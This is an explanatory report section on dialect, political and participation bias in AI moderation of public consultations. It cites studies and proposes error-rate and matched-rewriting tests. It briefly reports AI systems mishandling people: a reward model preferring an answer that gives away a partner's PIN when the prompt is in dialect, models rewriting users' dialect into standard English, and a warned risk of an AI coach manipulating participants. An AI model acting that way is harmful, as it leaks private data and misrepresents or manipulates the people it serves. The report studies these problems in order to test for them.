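Wrong flags can also make later models worse at understanding people. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that developers filter harmful text out of training data, and that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about minorities. Later models are then trained on less of those people's writing.

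### Dialects and other languages

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models judged speakers' employability, criminality and personality differently depending on their dialect. This prejudice persisted even when developers had reduced the models' overt racial bias. Also in 2024, Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse with several non-standard varieties of English.

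*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is a more recent test that comes closer to what a moderator does. It starts with 17,479 tweets in African American English. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each tweet in standard American English, then translated the result back into African American English. Six open models labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. A model that treats the dialects equally should give the same label whichever one the writer used.

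The study's main measure includes only tweets that a model labelled the same way in both African American English versions. Even among these tweets, rewriting in standard English changed the label 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

The higher figures do not by themselves show bias, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random would change its label in 67% of these cases without being biased against any dialect. A better check is to compare how often the label changes between dialects with how often it changes within one dialect. The study reports the between-dialect rate for all the tweets, and its other results allow a rough estimate of the within-dialect rate.

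| Model | Label changed between two African American versions (estimate) | Label changed between African American and standard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 15% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 8% | 21% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 4% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 48% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 53% |

The first four models show a clear dialect effect, since their labels were fairly stable until the dialect changed. The last two were erratic whatever the dialect, so they provide the weakest evidence of bias despite having the most striking figures. The study doesn't establish which label was correct, and its task, deciding whether a tweet is positive, is easier than working out what somebody wants from a council. All six models are small or old by current standards.

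The same study tested which dialect the models tended to write in. Given the start of a tweet in African American English and two possible endings, Phi-4 chose the standard English ending 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the African American English ending 63% of the time. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" pushed every model most strongly toward standard English. A mediator that tends toward standard English could rewrite a participant's words in it even after interpreting them correctly. The study cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose for themselves when a model used the dialect.

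Adjusting the models' internal activity while they wrote made them choose matching endings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, and worked better than changing the prompt. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a council using a commercial chatbot wouldn't have.

Summaries may also preserve some people's meaning better than others'. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), three small models summarised interviews about people's lives. The summaries reused a similar amount of each group's wording, but one model's summaries were closer in meaning to white men's interviews than to Black men's and women's. Another model did worse for Black men than for every other group. However, a language model measured this closeness and may handle some dialects less well, so readers from each group would need to confirm the difference.

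Hartmann and colleagues note that most tests of moderation software use English, and that tests in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic, often find worse performance. A consultation that accepts comments in several languages should therefore check the software's performance in each one.

### Predicting what people would choose

An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine predicts how participants would rank its draft statements. Tessler and colleagues compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot paper, where some people's votes don't reflect what they want even if the count is fair. They think the risk is greatest for underrepresented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and those who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They say the system still needs targeted tests on different groups.

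Mire and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose reward models by having each one pick the better of two answers to a prompt. When software translated the prompts and answers into African American English, average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the models. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly picked a refusal in standard English but picked an answer that gave the PIN away in African American English.

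All 17 models also scored the standard English answers higher than the translated ones. But translation by fixed rules can sound unnatural, and the pattern disappeared with pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, and nine scored African American English significantly higher. The researchers had to score these texts without a prompt, which may have affected the result. The drop in accuracy is therefore better supported than a general tendency to score the dialect lower, although it too was measured on translated text.

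A reward model can also favour a group's opinions regardless of how the group expresses them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models with survey answers from different social groups. The models' preferences consistently matched some groups' answers more closely than others', and the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, tended to be similar across models (correlation 0.67). Replacing one reward model with another might therefore leave the same people at a disadvantage.

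A mediator that reads each participant's own opinion may avoid some of this. Tessler and colleagues suggest that it could also account for its uncertainty about each person, instead of treating every prediction as a definite vote. They acknowledge that this wouldn't fully correct a biased model. A model can be wrong about someone even when its uncertainty is low.

### Short comments and personal stories

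People with little time or practice may write a single line, and others may describe what happened to them without naming a policy. In Canada's AI consultation, the shortest submissions matched the official summaries slightly less closely than longer ones. Sharoff (2026) argues in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that institutions often expect formal reasoning and may disregard contributions that break their conventions.

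*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that, for news articles with a personal tone, three browsers' summaries toned it down in 64% to 76% of cases. The summaries were also clearer, which may make the change worthwhile for news, but in a public consultation the personal part may be the evidence. If "I missed my daughter's school play because the 6:10 didn't come" is summarized as "Residents raised concerns about reliability", the council can no longer tell which bus failed to come or what someone missed because of it.

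*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that summarized a community's comments as 124 first-person stories, with citations to the people whose comments they used. Stories built mainly on experience led to more respect and trust across differences than stories built mainly on opinions. But each narrator combines several people, so readers could wrongly assume that one person lived through everything in a story, which makes it important that they can check the citations.

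### People with different politics

Developers and outside researchers often test political even-handedness with matched requests. They might ask a model to argue for raising a tax and then for cutting it, and compare how readily it complies and how well it argues each side. Röttger and colleagues (2025) built a related test, *IssueBench*, from millions of realistic requests for writing help. Hewitt and colleagues cite the *IssueBench* finding that political biases are highly correlated across models, so switching providers may not remove a slant.

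These tests leave out much of a moderator's job. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still summarise one side's comments less accurately. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) proposes that a summary of a debate should not systematically favour speakers because of their party, language or when they spoke, a standard that fits moderation better. Timing matters because models often make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. If one party usually speaks in the middle, the summary could represent it less well even if the model has no political preference.

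Neutral wording doesn't solve the problem either. As its title indicates, the browser study found that AI summaries reduced political bias in the news. Readers may want that from a newspaper, but a comment to the government is supposed to take a side. A moderator that softens "this tax is theft" to "some residents have concerns about the tax" makes the comment less partisan, but also makes it a less accurate account of the commenter's view.

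In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues tested how models influence people's opinions. They found that opinion changes after AI conversations correlated with those in Deliberative Polls. The correlation also held within groups defined by political party and by initial attitudes, which is some evidence that the result didn't depend on one party or on people who already supported the proposals.

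However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. Suppose a poll moved opinion on three proposals by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. If the model moved Democrats by the same amounts and Republicans by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be perfect for both parties, even though the model influenced Republicans three times as much. For the polls on American politics, the researchers could compare groups only by party, because results for other groups were unpublished, so the study can't show whether the model influenced people of different races or levels of education in the same way on those issues.

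Tessler and colleagues also report finding no statistical relationship between bias in the Habermas Machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. That is reassuring about small groups in the UK, but a different model or a more partisan setting would need its own check.

### Who agrees to take part

Equal treatment during a discussion doesn't help people who refuse to join. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. They showed each person six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising comments, checking facts or translating, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. They then asked how interested the person would be in taking part.

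Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI did the task. People also expected the discussion to be worse, on a measure that included whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

The drop in interest varies with people's views of AI. The study's estimates imply that AI would lower interest by about 0.47 points for somebody whose concern about AI's risks is one standard deviation above average, but by only 0.13 points for somebody whose concern is one standard deviation below. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance.

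Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide and say it doesn't follow familiar divides such as education. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. They tested whether education predicted interest in discussions generally, but their main analysis didn't test whether AI discouraged less educated people more than others.

The survey also measured what people said about an imagined event. In the Habermas Machine trials, people who had used the system preferred its statements to those of human mediators, so experience may reduce the reluctance. But organisers have to recruit people who have not yet used such a system. The survey's respondents were especially wary of AI summarising comments and organising arguments, which are among the tasks governments most want it to do. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

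AI moderation could seriously distort a consultation about AI itself, because the people who stay away would be those with the strongest objections to it. Organisers could offer a version run by people and compare who signs up for each.

### Inequality without AI

Participation in human discussion is also unequal, and automatically managing the speaking queue is not enough to make it equal. In a 2021 online Deliberative Poll of young Americans, held on a platform with automated moderation, men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after accounting for race and education. White participants also spoke longer than others, and on the first day, participants with less education were more likely to say nothing.

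But speaking more didn't reliably bring influence. Groups moved toward the initial views of their more advantaged members about half the time, roughly as expected by chance.

Human moderators don't necessarily correct such inequalities and may add their own. Hartmann and colleagues cite research documenting stereotypes among people who moderate online content. Some remedies don't require AI. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found that how much women spoke depended partly on how many women were in the group and whether it had to decide unanimously.

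AI could still help in ways that would be too expensive with human staff. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models can translate in real time, adjust the difficulty of a text, and help people express positions they struggle to put into words. Tessler and colleagues suggest an AI coach that asks each participant clarifying questions before the group meets, but they warn that a coach that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

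Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One model identifies what makes a sentence hard, and a larger one rewrites it. For example, it turns a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" for "males" and "females" into one about how long boys and girls born in Scotland were expected to live. The project judged that 92% to 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying.

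That figure shows how large the barrier is, but not that simpler documents would bring in more people or give them more influence. The closest evidence from a live discussion is the experiment in which an AI facilitator got the least active members to share more facts, but its reported results don't show whether this helped women or less educated people in particular.

Using models to help people write is riskier than using them to help people read. Sharoff suggests that models could turn personal stories into the structured arguments institutions expect. This might get a story taken seriously, but it could also remove the details that made it worth telling, much as a model deleted a student's "perhaps" when asked to fix an essay. The safest approach is to let the writer approve the new version and to give officials the original alongside it.

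### How to test for equal service

The most direct test compares error rates between groups. For a filter, the rate of wrongful flags is:

wrongful flag rate = acceptable comments flagged / all acceptable comments

Suppose a filter flags 20 of 1,000 acceptable comments in standard English and 10 of 100 in a dialect. Its overall error rate is 2.7%, but the rate is 2% for standard English and 10% for the dialect, so the filter is five times as likely to flag an acceptable comment if it is in the dialect. Researchers can compare groups in the same way for summaries by counting how often a summary misstates or omits a person's point.

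The test needs judges to decide what each comment means and whether it is acceptable. If the judges don't know the dialect, they may make the same mistakes as the model, and the test won't detect those mistakes. At least some of the judges should come from the group being studied.

The test also needs about 430 comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. Many consultations don't get that many from a small language community, so organisers may have to combine comments from several consultations.

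Matched rewriting needs fewer real comments, and nobody has to record participants' race or background. Researchers express one opinion in several ways and check whether the moderator treats the versions alike:

- Original: "Ain't nobody riding that bus at noon."
- Same dialect, different words: "Ain't nobody taking that noon bus."
- Standard English: "Nobody rides that bus at noon."

Speakers of the dialect should first confirm that the versions mean the same thing and sound natural. The second version is a control. If the moderator's response changes as often between the first and second versions as between the first and third, the moderator is unreliable but not necessarily biased against the dialect. Studies without this control can easily confuse unreliability with bias.

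The method also works for register. Researchers could write the complaint about the 6:10 bus as a personal story and as a formal request for a more reliable evening service. They would place each version in the same set of 200 comments and have the model summarise each set 100 times. If the formal version appeared in 70 summaries and the story in 40, the story form alone would have reduced the complaint's chance of being included by nearly half.

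Rewriting comments in another dialect can't show how real groups fare overall, because groups also differ in what they want, how much they write and whether they take part. Comparing error rates on real comments captures more of these differences but can't isolate the cause of a gap, so organisers need both tests. They should also give the same comments to human moderators, because replacing the model with people won't help the writers if people misread the dialect just as often.
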